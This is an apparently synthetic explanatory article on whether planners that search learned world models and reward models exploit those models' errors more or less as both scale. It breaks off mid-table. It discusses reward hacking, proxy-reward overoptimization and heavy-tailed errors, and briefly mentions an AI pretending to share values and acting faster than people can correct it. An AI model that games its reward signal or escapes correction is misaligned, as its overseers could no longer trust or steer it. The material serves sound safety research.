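# Planners That Exploit World-Model Errors: Does Scaling Both Make It Worse or Better?

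## World models, planners and what it means to exploit an error

A world model is a learned model that predicts the next state, and often the reward, from the current state and a proposed action. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in their survey *World Models*, write this as a probability distribution, p(s′, o′, r | s, a), over the next state s′, observation o′ and reward r, given the state s and action a. An agent can feed the predicted state back into the model with another action to predict further ahead. Researchers call such a chain of predictions a rollout, and many call the model itself a dynamics model.

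The idea of a world model is older than deep learning. Jürgen Schmidhuber's early version paired a controller with a module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions, and in 2018 David Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents entirely inside simulations generated by a neural network. Later systems include DeepMind's MuZero, which reached superhuman play in several games without access to their rules, and the Dreamer series, whose agents learn behaviour from imagined rollouts. The term has since spread to video generators, where it is used more loosely. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) defines world models by function. It does not treat plausible footage as sufficient, because a video model may produce it without capturing what a robot's actions do, which is the part a planner needs.

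While a world model predicts what will happen, a reward model scores how good an outcome or answer is, standing in for the people or the task it imitates. Usually, researchers show people two answers, or two clips of a robot, record which one they prefer, and train a network whose scores reproduce those choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies reward models for language systems. It uses "proxy reward" for the learned score that an optimiser pursues and "gold reward" for the score that counts as the truth in its experiments. A system may depend on a world model, a reward model or both, and planning against a wrong model causes much the same trouble in each case.

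A planner is any procedure that chooses actions by comparing their predicted results. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) gives a clear example in which a simulated robot arm has to open a drawer. A small policy that imitates demonstrations supplies a default plan for the next 20 steps. At every step the planner makes 256 noisy variations on that plan, simulates each one, and adds up the reward model's scores over the plan. It then averages the variations, giving one with total score J a weight proportional to exp(J/λ), executes the first action of the average, and plans again from the arm's new state. The temperature λ sets how strongly the scores affect the weights. At a very high temperature every variation counts equally, and no search takes place. As the temperature nears zero, all the weight goes to the top-scoring variation, and the procedure becomes best-of-n, which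 samples n candidates and keeps the one that the model scores highest.

Game programs search a tree of moves and replies, while gradient planners adjust a plan in small steps, each in the direction that improves its predicted result. Some systems don't search at decision time because they run a policy already trained inside the model. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) sorts the uses of a learned dynamics model into four: planning online, sending gradients back through rollouts to improve a policy, using rollouts to sharpen estimates of long-run value, and generating practice data for an ordinary reinforcement learner. In all four, the model's predictions determine which behaviour is selected.

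### Ways to make a planner or a model stronger

The simplest way to strengthen a planner is to raise its search budget, either with more candidates or with more rounds of improvement on the same candidates. This can help surprisingly little. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested planning for a simulated robot navigating a maze, with the world model kept fixed. When the planner had five times as many starting candidates for its lowest-level plans, mean success was 70%, compared with 72% before.

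A planner can also look further ahead. The discount factor γ, a number a little below 1 that shrinks later rewards, gives an effective horizon of 1/(1−γ), which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. A longer horizon lets the planner account for more distant rewards, but every extra step relies on the predictions before it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026) bound the resulting error in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's one-step predictions err by at most δ, a simple version of their bound allows two policies to be misranked by up to about 100δ at an effective horizon of 10 and about 10,000δ at a horizon of 100. They note that the actual misranking may be much smaller. Measured errors can grow much less with the horizon. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), the planners' predicted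 returns exceeded the returns they received by 2.05 to 2.19 at a horizon of 10 steps and by 2.41 to 2.56 at 30 steps, although the 10-step figures pool a wider set of models.

The remaining route is a better proposer of plans, often called a policy prior, which is a learned guess at good actions that steers which plans the search examines. Liu and colleagues compared proposers by saving 300 states of the maze simulator, taking eight candidate plans from each source at each state, and executing every one. When long gradient searches supplied the candidates, the plan the model ranked highest was actually the best of the eight 12.0% of the time, which is chance. The model also overrated these candidates by 17.4 on average, in units of squared distance from the goal. When the candidates came from a network that had learned to propose plans from recorded movements, the top-ranked plan was best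 22% of the time, the overrating fell to 1.2, and the chosen plans ended slightly nearer the goal. Both results used the same frozen model. A planner that improves by this route may therefore exploit its model less, because its candidates stay where the model is accurate.

A model can have more parameters, learn from more data of the same kind, or learn from data about what the planner actually does. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) describes a mismatch that makes the last option worth treating separately. Training measures a model's error on recorded actions, while planning compares candidate actions, most of which nobody has tried. A low average error on data like the training data is therefore weak evidence of a low worst-case error, meaning the largest error on any input. One of Bakshi and Bose's drawer models, trained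 on 500 labelled comparisons, agreed with held-out comparisons 88% of the time, but its scores for the planner's own candidates were almost uncorrelated with the real return (a correlation of 0.07).

Using half of the 500 labels on trajectories the planner itself had produced raised its return at the hardest search setting from 504 to 834. Quadrupling the ordinary labels to 2,000 instead raised it to 948. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe the same loop on a real robot, which collects data under its current policy, retrains its dynamics model and repeats.

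Joint scaling means strengthening the world model and the planner together. Most experiments vary one and hold the other fixed, so their results may not show what happens when both scale.

### What counts as exploiting an error

Model exploitation is choosing a plan because the learned model overrates it. This requires no intent, since a planner ranks plans by score, and an error in a plan's favour raises its score just as real merit does. In Bakshi and Bose's drawer task, with the 500-label reward model and the most intensive search, the arm sometimes lifted its hand into a part of the workspace that was absent from the training data but that the model rated highly. The drawer stayed shut in 9 of 20 runs. The planner simulated with the true physics, so the error was in the reward model's scores.

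Formal definitions of exploitation differ. Frauenknecht and colleagues give the common one, which treats exploitation as an overestimate, with the real return falling short of the predicted return by up to some amount C. Bhamidipaty and colleagues define it by ranking instead, so a model is exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the second actually performs better. A model that overrates every plan by exactly 5 looks badly exploited under the first definition, but the planner chooses the same plan it would have chosen with a perfect model. Something like this probably explains the roughly constant excess of 2 in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, where the planners used a deliberately optimistic estimate of long-run value and all overshot by nearly the same amount.

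The ranking definition has the opposite weakness, because almost every learned model is exploitable under it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that on any sufficiently rich set of policies, two models that do not order the policies identically must reverse at least one pair, unless one of the models rates every policy the same. Scaling is therefore unlikely to make a model unexploitable, but it could change how much a particular planner loses as a result.

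### Three quantities that can grow

People who say that exploitation grows with scale may have any of three quantities in mind, and these can move in opposite directions.

The prediction gap is the predicted return of the chosen plan minus the return it actually earns. Liu and colleagues measured it at 720 states while their gradient planner took up to 90 improvement steps against the fixed model. The real distance from the goal fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps, then was 22.8 after 30 and 23.4 after 90. Meanwhile, the gap nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. A wider gap makes the predicted return less reliable, but here the steps after the first 10 left the robot about as far from the goal and used more computing.

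The turning point is the amount of search beyond which the real return starts to fall, and optimising past it is called overoptimization. For planners that weight plans by exp(J/λ), Bakshi and Bose prove that harder search raises the weighted plans' average real return exactly as long as predicted and real returns correlate positively among the plans the planner currently favours. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, their planner's return fell from 480 with gentle search to 262 with hard search. When the planner used the true reward instead of the learned one, harder search raised its return from 884 to 980.

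A falling return does not prove exploitation, however. On another task, a hopping robot, harder search reduced the return from 575 to 396 even with the true reward, because the planner's 20-step horizon was too short to include the falls. Small samples can also mislead. In *When More Planning Hurts*, Chen (2026) gave one planning decision 4, 8 or 12 improvement steps against fixed models and counted 9, 8 and 7 successes in 16 trials. The extra steps did find better-scoring plans that then failed, but every change came from one of the eight scenes.

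A planner can gain on average and still occasionally choose a ruinous plan. Bakshi and Bose compared their standard planner at its hardest setting with a cautious rule that was given the size of the reward model's errors. The standard planner gained more on average in ten of thirteen settings. At its worst state, however, it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations of plan return, while the cautious rule lost nothing at any of 2,042 states. A planner that replans at every step visits many states, so it has many chances to reach one where its plan is ruinous.

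### The optimizer's curse and a worked example

A prediction gap can arise even if the model has no systematic flaw. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to receive less than that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, because selection favours options whose values happen to be overestimated. In their proof, the winning estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. The estimate for the best option is right on average, and that option is worth at least as much as the one chosen.

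The disappointment grows with the number of options and shrinks as their true values differ more, because noise then changes the pick less often. For options of equal true value, it is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimate with three options and 1.54 with ten, according to figures from the original paper reprinted in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's *Correction to The Optimizer's Curse* (2007), which replaces the 0.22 they first printed.

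Suppose a planner chooses among n plans whose real values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model's prediction for each plan is its real value plus an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ, and the planner picks the plan with the highest prediction. Predictions then have a standard deviation of √(1+σ²), so the winning prediction averages m√(1+σ²), where m is the expected largest of n draws from a standard bell curve. The value of m is 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.85 for n = 10,000. Gao and colleagues give a formula for this kind of noise, in which a plan's real value is on average its prediction multiplied by 1/(1+σ²). This multiplier is one half when σ = 1 and four fifths when σ = 0.5.

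| Candidates (n) | Model error (σ) | Predicted | Really earned | Prediction gap | Chance that the chosen plan is worse than an average one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | about 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 4.31 | 3.44 | 0.86 | below 1 in a billion |

(The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures.) Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 with the same model widens the gap between predicted and real value by about half. By that measure exploitation has grown, yet the planner's choices have a higher real value and bad picks are rarer. The real value keeps rising with n because it stays a fixed share of a rising prediction. Halving the model's error at n = 10,000 then cuts the gap to 0.86, less than half the gap at n = 100 with the original error.

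Smith and Winkler correct each estimate by combining it with prior knowledge using Bayes' rule. With σ = 1, this halves every prediction and, on average, removes the gap. The planner still picks the same plan, because halving every prediction doesn't change the plans' order. The correction changes decisions only where the model is more reliable about some plans than others.

The reassuring results in the table all depend on assuming errors that are modest in size, unrelated to a plan's real value, and equally spread for every plan, however strange. Gao and colleagues point out that noise like this can never make the real reward fall as the proxy rises. They did see it fall, so there had to be another cause, and they mainly suspect answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Errors that are usually tiny but very rarely enormous would also undermine the table's results, because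 a large enough search would find the enormous ones. Errors that all plans share do no harm, because they cancel when the planner compares plans. Much of the dispute about scale is over which of these kinds of error a large learned model makes once a strong planner starts choosing its inputs.

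## The case that exploitation shrinks as world models improve

People who expect exploitation to shrink with scale think that a well-trained model makes mostly small errors, and that an agent can usually find and recover from the larger ones. Few of them have written about planners and model errors in quite these terms, so the strongest version of their case draws on several people's work, some on AI risk in general and some on agent design.

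*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) comes closest to stating the view for learned values, which serve as the reward model here. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, uses d for the distance between the values people train an AI system to have and the values it ends up with. Training on a finite number of examples always leaves some distance, and might also produce a system that only pretends to share the values. If developers avoid that second outcome, she thinks d is plausibly very small and "gets smaller with more data". She also grants that nobody knows how small d has to be.

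Grace mainly compares human values to faces. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile, because leaving out a single component, such as boredom, could produce a future that repeats one perfect moment forever. Grace replies that a face without a nose also stops looking like a face, yet image generators trained on photographs don't leave out noses. People leave out whole components when they write a list from memory. A network trained on many examples makes smaller errors, and she sees no obvious way for those to be catastrophic.

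The comparison is weak in one respect, because a face generator produces typical faces, while a planner does something closer to searching a billion candidates for the one its reward model rates highest. Grace reports once seeing a generated face made of neon green goo, and guesses that developers could make such failures very rare. That would be enough for someone who looks at a few faces, but a planner that examines millions of candidates could still find the goo face if it scored well. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, also argue that AI systems' values could differ from people's by more than is commonly acknowledged.

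Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose's optimistic essay *AI is easy to control* is about controlling AI in general, so it bears on planners only indirectly. It puts the risk of human extinction from future AI at 1%, according to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a critical reply by Steven Byrnes.

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes an agent that tests courses of action inside a learned world model before trying them in reality. The proposal contains most of the parts that the optimistic case relies on, but LeCun doesn't claim that exploitation disappears with scale, and he counts the design and training of world models among "the main obstacles towards real progress in AI".

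David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) make this case most boldly in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which describes agents whose world model is "continually updated to correct any errors in its predictions", with scalable planning on top. As a precedent they cite AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, for its "impressive and potentially unlimited scalability" with network size, experience and thinking time. AlphaZero is an example of joint scaling, but it searched with the exact rules of each game, so only its learned judgements of moves and positions could be wrong.

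### Why a larger search adds so little error

The main mathematical argument is that a larger search widens the prediction gap very slowly, while a better model narrows it quickly. The chance that one draw from a standard normal distribution exceeds t falls roughly as exp(−t²/2). The largest of n draws is therefore near the value of t where n·exp(−t²/2) = 1, so m, the expected largest draw in the previous section's worked example, is approximately √(2 ln n).

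The gap in that example is m·σ²/√(1+σ²), where σ is the size of the model's errors relative to the spread of real values. When σ is small, this is close to m·σ². Gao and colleagues' interpretation of their formula accounts for the square, because they take the optimisation to divide between real value and noise in proportion to their variances, and the variance of the noise is σ².

Halving a small σ thus cuts the gap to a quarter. To restore the old gap, the planner would have to quadruple √(2 ln n), which means multiplying ln n by 16, or raising n to its 16th power. A planner that began with 100 candidates would need 10³². The square-root rule is only approximate at ordinary values of n, and a more careful calculation gives about 10²³, still far more candidates than any planner could evaluate. The effect is weaker for larger errors, but halving σ from 1 to 0.5 still offsets raising n to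 roughly its 10th power.

Exploitation can shrink even when a more accurate model requires far more data. Suppose that halving the model's error takes 1,000 times as much training data, and that the planner's search budget also grows 1,000-fold, from 100 candidates to 100,000. The larger search widens the gap by about three quarters, but the smaller error then divides it by about four, leaving it at less than half its original size.

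This argument depends on how the errors are distributed. Gao and colleagues derive their formula for normally distributed true values, with independent noise that is either normally distributed or never exceeds a small bound. In the bounded case, the formula is approximate and becomes more accurate as the bound shrinks. The errors don't have to be exactly normal, but the argument fails if there are rare, very large errors.

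Suppose a model's ordinary errors have σ = 0.1, and that for one plan in a million the model also adds a spurious bonus of 10. A planner with 100 candidates has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding such a plan. With 10 million candidates, it finds about ten and picks the best of them, whose true value is about 1.5. Without the bonuses, it would have picked a plan worth more than 5. The bonuses add only 1% to the model's mean squared error, so they would barely show up in an ordinary accuracy test. Halving σ doesn't remove the bonuses unless the extra training happens to remove them too.

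A character in the dialogue *and all the shoggoths merely players* similarly objects that learned functions have "weird squiggles" that become deadly once a powerful AI optimises over them. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether large models have such squiggles.

The 16th-power rule covers only the number of candidates, but a planner can also look further ahead. In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Bhamidipaty and colleagues derive a safe horizon, an effective horizon within which the model cannot misrank policies by more than a chosen tolerance. A more accurate model has a longer safe horizon, which supports the optimists' case. But the simple version of the bound grows with the square of the horizon, so looking ten times further ahead with the same guarantee requires one-step errors 100 times smaller. That is a worst case, but a planner that looks further ahead has no protection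 as favourable as the logarithm.

### Planners that start from familiar plans

The calculation above takes the candidates as given, but most strong planners sample them from a policy prior. With best-of-n, this limits how likely the planner is to choose an unusual plan. If the prior proposes a plan with probability p, a planner that samples n candidates chooses it with probability at most n·p.

A better proposer offers strange plans less often, which lowers p, and good plans more often, so the planner needs fewer samples. Gao and colleagues give the KL divergence of best-of-n from its starting policy as ln n − (n−1)/n, which is about 6 nats for 1,000 samples and only about 10 nats for 60,000.

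In LeCun's design, the proposer improves along with the rest of the system. The agent first plans slowly with its world model. It then trains a fast policy module to imitate those plans, and starts later searches from the module's suggestions. If the agent also acts on these plans and learns from the results, its data covers the same situations as its proposals, and the planner rarely has to rely on the model outside them.

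The game-player MuZero uses a softer version of the same idea. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, set out the rule by which its tree search chooses which action to examine next. It takes the action with the highest value of

Q + c · π · √N / (1 + N_a)

where Q is the model's current estimate of the action's value, π is the prior's probability for the action, N is the number of visits to all actions at that point in the tree, and N_a is the number of visits to this one. The factor c starts at about 1.25 and rises slowly with N.

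After 50 visits in total, an unvisited action with a prior probability of 0.5 gets a bonus of about 4.4. One with a prior probability of 0.001 gets about 0.009, so the search does not select it unless its Q is already high. He et al. argue that the prior indirectly accounts for the model's uncertainty, because it steers the search towards actions where the model is more accurate.

But this protection weakens as the search budget grows. The bonus contains √N, so after a million visits the same unlikely action gets a bonus of about 5.2, which would be more than enough to make the search examine it when Q runs from 0 to 1. The n·p limit for best-of-n also rises in proportion to n. A prior can keep a planner of a given strength near familiar plans, but a much stronger planner needs a sharper prior to stay equally close.

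The familiar region can also drift. LeCun's policy module and MuZero's prior both learn from the planner's output, so each round of planning starts where the previous one finished. This is safe as long as the model keeps training on fresh data from wherever the agent goes. If a system instead trains a policy repeatedly against a frozen model, nothing stops the policy from drifting further. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with reinforcement learning, the KL divergence from the starting policy grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps.

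A prior that keeps the planner away from the model's errors may also stop it from finding better plans. He et al. found that MuZero's model became less accurate for policies further from the ones that had collected its data, which limited how much planning could improve on the data-collecting policies.

Restricting the planner to a short list of familiar policies does not, in general, guarantee that it will avoid exploiting world-model errors. For reward models, Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that nearly any finite list of policies has an imperfect proxy reward that tells some of them apart and never reverses the true order of any two. Bhamidipaty and colleagues hoped for the same result for world models but found a counterexample, and they leave open which conditions would be enough. The counterexample does not show how much performance a reversal would lose, however, and among a few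 well-understood plans the loss may be tiny.

### Mistakes that become training data

When the planner picks a plan because the model overrates it and the agent carries it out, the result falls short of the prediction. This gives the model a training example that targets the error the planner exploited. LeCun's agent can learn this way even when it acts on reflex, by predicting the next state and using the observed state as the training target.

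Collecting new data tends to remove the errors that cause exploitation, because an agent tries the plans that its model overrates and discovers those errors. Errors that make the model underrate a plan can last indefinitely, since the agent never tries that plan, but the resulting missed opportunities are usually less harmful than exploitation.

Suppose a model overrates 50 kinds of plan, and the agent loses 5 only the first time it tries each one. Its total loss from exploitation is 250 however long it runs, which averages 0.025 per attempt over 10,000 attempts. A stronger planner would find the 50 errors sooner but lose the same total. Scaling the planner would therefore hardly matter, while an agent with a larger model that generalises from each mistake to similar plans would lose less.

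The picture assumes that one trial corrects each error, that a correction doesn't create new errors elsewhere, and that the supply of errors is limited. The "big world hypothesis", which Sutton himself holds along with Khurram Javed, gives a reason to doubt the last assumption. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes it as the view that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so agents have to keep updating their approximations. Correction may therefore have to continue for as long as the agent operates, and a developer can't expect to train a model until it is right and then freeze it.

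Errors in a reward model are harder to catch because they may never produce a surprise. When the arm in Bakshi and Bose's drawer task raised its hand into a part of the workspace that the reward model overrated, the movement matched the planner's prediction and scored highly. An agent can detect such a mistake only with information from outside the reward model, such as human labels of the result.

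Silver and Sutton propose to supply the outside source by letting the reward change with experience. If a user asks an agent to improve their fitness, for example, a neural network could combine signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward for the agent to optimise, and the user's reports of satisfaction would be used to adjust the network. They write that this way, misaligned rewards "can often be incrementally corrected over time by trial and error". In another example, the reward function of an agent that makes paperclips changes in response to signs of human concern, before the agent has used up the Earth's resources.

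The paperclip example works because the harm builds up slowly, people can see it, and they can still change the reward. An irreversible action removes all three conditions. If one of the 50 errors above led to a mistake that nobody could undo, the average loss of 0.025 would not matter, because the agent would never reach the later attempts over which that loss is averaged. A stronger planner would also tend to reach that error sooner. Silver and Sutton partly accept this, saying that agents acting on their own over long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that their approach comes with "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Their essay contains no experiment that measures how exploitation changes as such agents scale.

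LeCun shares this concern about trials, calling learning by interaction "expensive and dangerous". He writes that a self-driving car might need thousands of trials to learn not to take a bend too fast, while people mostly avoid fatal mistakes because they can predict them. He proposes that machines learn most of their world model by watching. This would reduce the number of dangerous trials, but the recordings they learn from may not cover the plans that most need checking.

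### Discounting uncertain predictions

A planner could avoid many of these trials if it had good estimates of where its model is likely to be wrong. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction would then pull the least reliable predictions most strongly towards the planner's prior expectation. Suppose, as before, that real values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A familiar plan with a predicted value of 2 and an error size of 0.5 has a corrected value of 2 × 1/(1+0.25), or 1.6. A strange plan with a predicted value of 3 and an error size of 2 has a corrected value of 3 × 1/(1+4), or 0.6. The correction therefore changes the planner's choice from the strange plan to the familiar one.

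With the right prior, the correction removes the expected overestimate. The corrected value is a plan's average real value given everything the planner has seen. Choosing the plan with the highest corrected value uses no additional information, so the chosen plan's real value equals its corrected value on average. This is true for any number of candidates and doesn't require Gaussian errors. More search can't reduce the expected real return either, because the planner can always keep the plan it already had.

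The correction would even remove the spurious bonuses described earlier. Under that example's assumptions, only about one plan in 10²³ is really worth 10 or more, while one in a million carries a false bonus of 10. A planner that accounted for both would treat a prediction of 10 as almost certainly due to a false bonus and correct it to about 0.

The correction works only if the planner's prior includes the bonuses. If the planner instead models all errors as Gaussian with σ = 0.1, as an ordinary accuracy test would suggest, it multiplies the prediction of 10 by 1/1.01 and gets 9.9. This removes only 1% of the error, because the whole prediction is error. This is a serious limit, since the most damaging errors are likely to be the ones the designers left out of the prior.

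A world model's own uncertainty may not help much against exploitation. LeCun wants his model to represent several possible futures, which covers uncertainty about the world. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives the example of a driver who slows down at an intersection in case another car fails to stop. But LeCun also lists errors that come from limited data, capacity and computing power, and a planner exploits these. A model could represent the other driver's options perfectly and still be confidently wrong about how its own car behaves on ice.

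Bakshi and Bose gave their cautious rule the size of the reward model's errors. Outside the laboratory, a planner would have to rely on another learned estimate for this, and a strong search will tend to favour plans for which that estimate is too low.

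## The case that exploitation grows as search gets stronger

People who expect exploitation to grow with scale think that every estimate a planner relies on has upward errors, and that a stronger planner is better at finding them. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the general argument in *Goodhart's Curse*, which combines the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. He expects the problem to get worse as an AI system becomes more powerful, because the system will search more options and find "smaller loopholes".

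In one of his examples, an agent chooses among ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them are typically off by $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and the estimates are typically off by $100. The agent will pick one of the bad five about 90% of the time. With a better model, whose estimates for the bad five were typically off by only $10, the agent would pick one of them about 0.3% of the time.

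Yudkowsky accepts that learning removes errors of this kind but thinks it leaves others in place. He distinguishes what people value, the formal target that designers tell a system to learn, and the system's current estimate of that target. More data brings the estimate closer to the target, but doesn't correct a target that the designers defined wrongly. Suppose they define human values as whatever human brains want most. While the system knows little about brains, it treats a person shouting "stop" as evidence about its target. Once it has scanned a brain and worked out that the target is to give people heroin, it learns nothing more from the shouting. An agent that is cautious only because it is uncertain may therefore lose its caution as it learns more.

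This argument applies better to reward models than to dynamics models. A dynamics model learns from what happened next, which nobody has to define, so better learning brings its predictions closer to the truth wherever it has data.

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Adam Gleave and the research nonprofit FAR.AI suggest that the worst-case performance of learned models in general may keep lagging behind their average performance as systems become more capable. Many plans for making a powerful AI system safe use a second learned system, typically a reward model, to judge or check it. Training the main system to score highly also pushes it towards the reward model's errors. Gleave and FAR.AI rate the risk of exploitation as high in this arrangement and as low to medium for a system trained to imitate people. They also warn that the main system may find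 errors faster than people can correct them, which would undermine the hope of turning those errors into useful training data.

They grant that greater capability often improves worst-case performance too. Most of their evidence comes from deliberate attacks on classifiers, language models and Go programs. They give a 20% chance that somebody solves the problem before AI transforms the world, 45% that it happens afterwards and 35% that it never happens. They would count the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe, even if smaller errors remained.

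Some alignment researchers expect that strengthening the evaluator along with the planner won't reduce exploitation. Others hope it will, because judging a plan is easier than inventing one. The sceptics agree that this is true of honest proposals, but argue that a planner optimising an evaluator's score is in effect designing plans to fool it. This is a good reason to expect the contest between planner and evaluator to continue at every scale, but it doesn't settle which one gains the advantage.

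### Rare errors and the number of plans

Yudkowsky says the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse "have not yet been written out in a convincing way". If predictions and real values follow a joint normal distribution, as in problems like Smith and Winkler's where the estimates are equally noisy, choosing the highest prediction remains the best strategy at any search budget. The case for growing exploitation therefore depends on errors with a different distribution.

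Suppose a model overrates one plan in 10,000 by so much that the planner chooses any such plan it examines. If p is the fraction of overrated plans, then n random candidates include at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to n·p when n·p is small. A planner that examines 100 plans encounters an overrated one 1% of the time, and a planner that examines 10,000 encounters one 63% of the time. The model would have to make a hundredth as many of these errors to bring the second planner's rate down to 1%.

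The optimists' calculation assumes small, normally distributed errors, and halving the size of those errors makes up for raising the number of candidates to roughly its 16th power. If errors are instead rare and large, halving their number makes up only for doubling the candidates, so they have to become rarer as fast as the search budget grows.

An agent also plans more than once. If its search has an independent 1% chance of encountering an overrated plan at each decision, it has about a 63% chance of encountering at least one over 100 decisions. Learning from the first mistake may prevent the rest, as long as the agent survives it.

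Counting candidates can also understate how hard a planner searches. Suppose that in each of ten rounds, a planner makes 256 variations on its current plan and keeps the one with the highest score. It examines only 2,560 plans, but any particular final plan can be up to 256¹⁰, or about 10²⁴, times as likely as it would be if the planner kept a random variation each round. Such a search could reach an error that random sampling would practically never find. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about gradient ascent, which selects from a vast space of options without scoring each one.

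Step-by-step search gains this advantage only if scores rise on the way to the error. If one plan has a wrong score and its neighbours all have accurate ones, the planner has no rising scores to follow and finds the error only by luck. We would need to know how errors are arranged, as well as how many there are, to predict what a stronger search will do.

The arithmetic also leaves out how much harm each error does. If the overrated plans are otherwise ordinary, a planner that picks one ends up with an ordinary plan, as if it had not searched. That loss is minor for a game-playing program but could be serious for a system in which most plans do damage.

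### Errors with heavy tails

Real errors probably come in all sizes, so exploitation depends on how quickly the larger ones become rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this for reward models. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. The power laws that often describe financial losses have heavy tails, unlike bell curves, whose tails are light.

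Developers often penalise a system for KL divergence from its starting policy, hoping to keep it where the reward model is accurate. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward model's scores have a heavy tail under the starting policy, then some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the starting one, but very occasionally gives an answer with an enormous score.

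Suppose that under the starting policy the score exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x of 1 or more. A new policy gives answers scoring above some level t with probability 10/t, and otherwise behaves as before. This raises the average score by about 15. The KL divergence of the new policy from the starting policy is about 0.15 nats if t is 1,000, and about 0.0003 nats if t is 1,000,000. If scores under the starting policy instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require at least 112 nats.

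The real value hardly changes. If it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a policy within 0.0003 nats of the old one can raise its average by at most about 0.02. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, meaning a huge gain in proxy reward with no gain in real value. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training reaches them. The researchers think that if developers raise the score while only penalising divergence, the score and the divergence will probably both grow, which may leave room for real improvement. If developers instead fix the divergence, the researchers think real value is likely to end up close to where it started.

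They prove a similar result for a planner that accepts only plans scoring above a threshold, a method closely related to best-of-n. If the errors are independent of real value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average real value of accepted plans back to that of an unselected plan. This happens because a very high score usually comes from an ordinary plan with one enormous error when the tails are heavy, whereas with light tails it usually combines a good plan with a favorable error.

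A model can look very accurate on average and still have this problem. Suppose that real values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the model adds to each an error that exceeds x with probability (0.1/x)³. Its predictions then correlate at 0.996 with the real values, but the largest of n errors is around 0.1 times the cube root of n.

| Candidates | Best real value available | Typical size of the largest error |
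|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 10 |

A planner choosing among 100 candidates mostly picks a plan for its real value, but one choosing among a million picks the plan with the largest error, which is on average only slightly better than a random plan. Halving every error would let the planner examine eight times as many candidates before the largest error reached the same size, so the model would still have to improve steadily as the search grows.

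Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, have heavy-tailed scores. Scores for thousands of random strings and generated answers mostly looked like bell curves, though the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They then used an automated attack to search for strings that the larger model would rate highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. A policy that used this string 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence from the base policy of about 13 nats.

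That is reassuring about this failure in these models. But a sample of 30,000 strings is too small to learn much about errors rarer than one in 30,000, and the attack covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. We also can't tell from two models by different developers whether tails get lighter or heavier as models grow.

Light-tailed errors are not enough to make strong search safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the KL penalty raises real value without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of real value. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw real reward fall under strong optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think this most likely happened because the errors depended on how good the answers were.

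They give a simple example of how this can happen. Real values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The model scores very good and very bad plans exactly, but for plans within one standard deviation of the average it adds a bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 2. A plan can then score above 6 because its real value is above 6, which happens about once in a billion plans, or because it is a near-average plan with a large positive error, which happens about once in a thousand. A planner that only accepts very high scores will therefore pick near-average plans almost every time. This happens even though the model isn't biased towards plans of any particular quality and every error comes from a bell curve.

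### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which a score can stop tracking a goal once somebody optimises it. The definitions suggest that improving the world model would help with some of these more than others.

| Kind | What goes wrong for a planner | What is likely to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The plan with the highest score is partly just lucky | Smaller errors, whatever makes them smaller |
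| Extremal | The score tracks the goal for ordinary plans, but search reaches plans where it doesn't | Data from the unusual plans, or a model that generalises to them |
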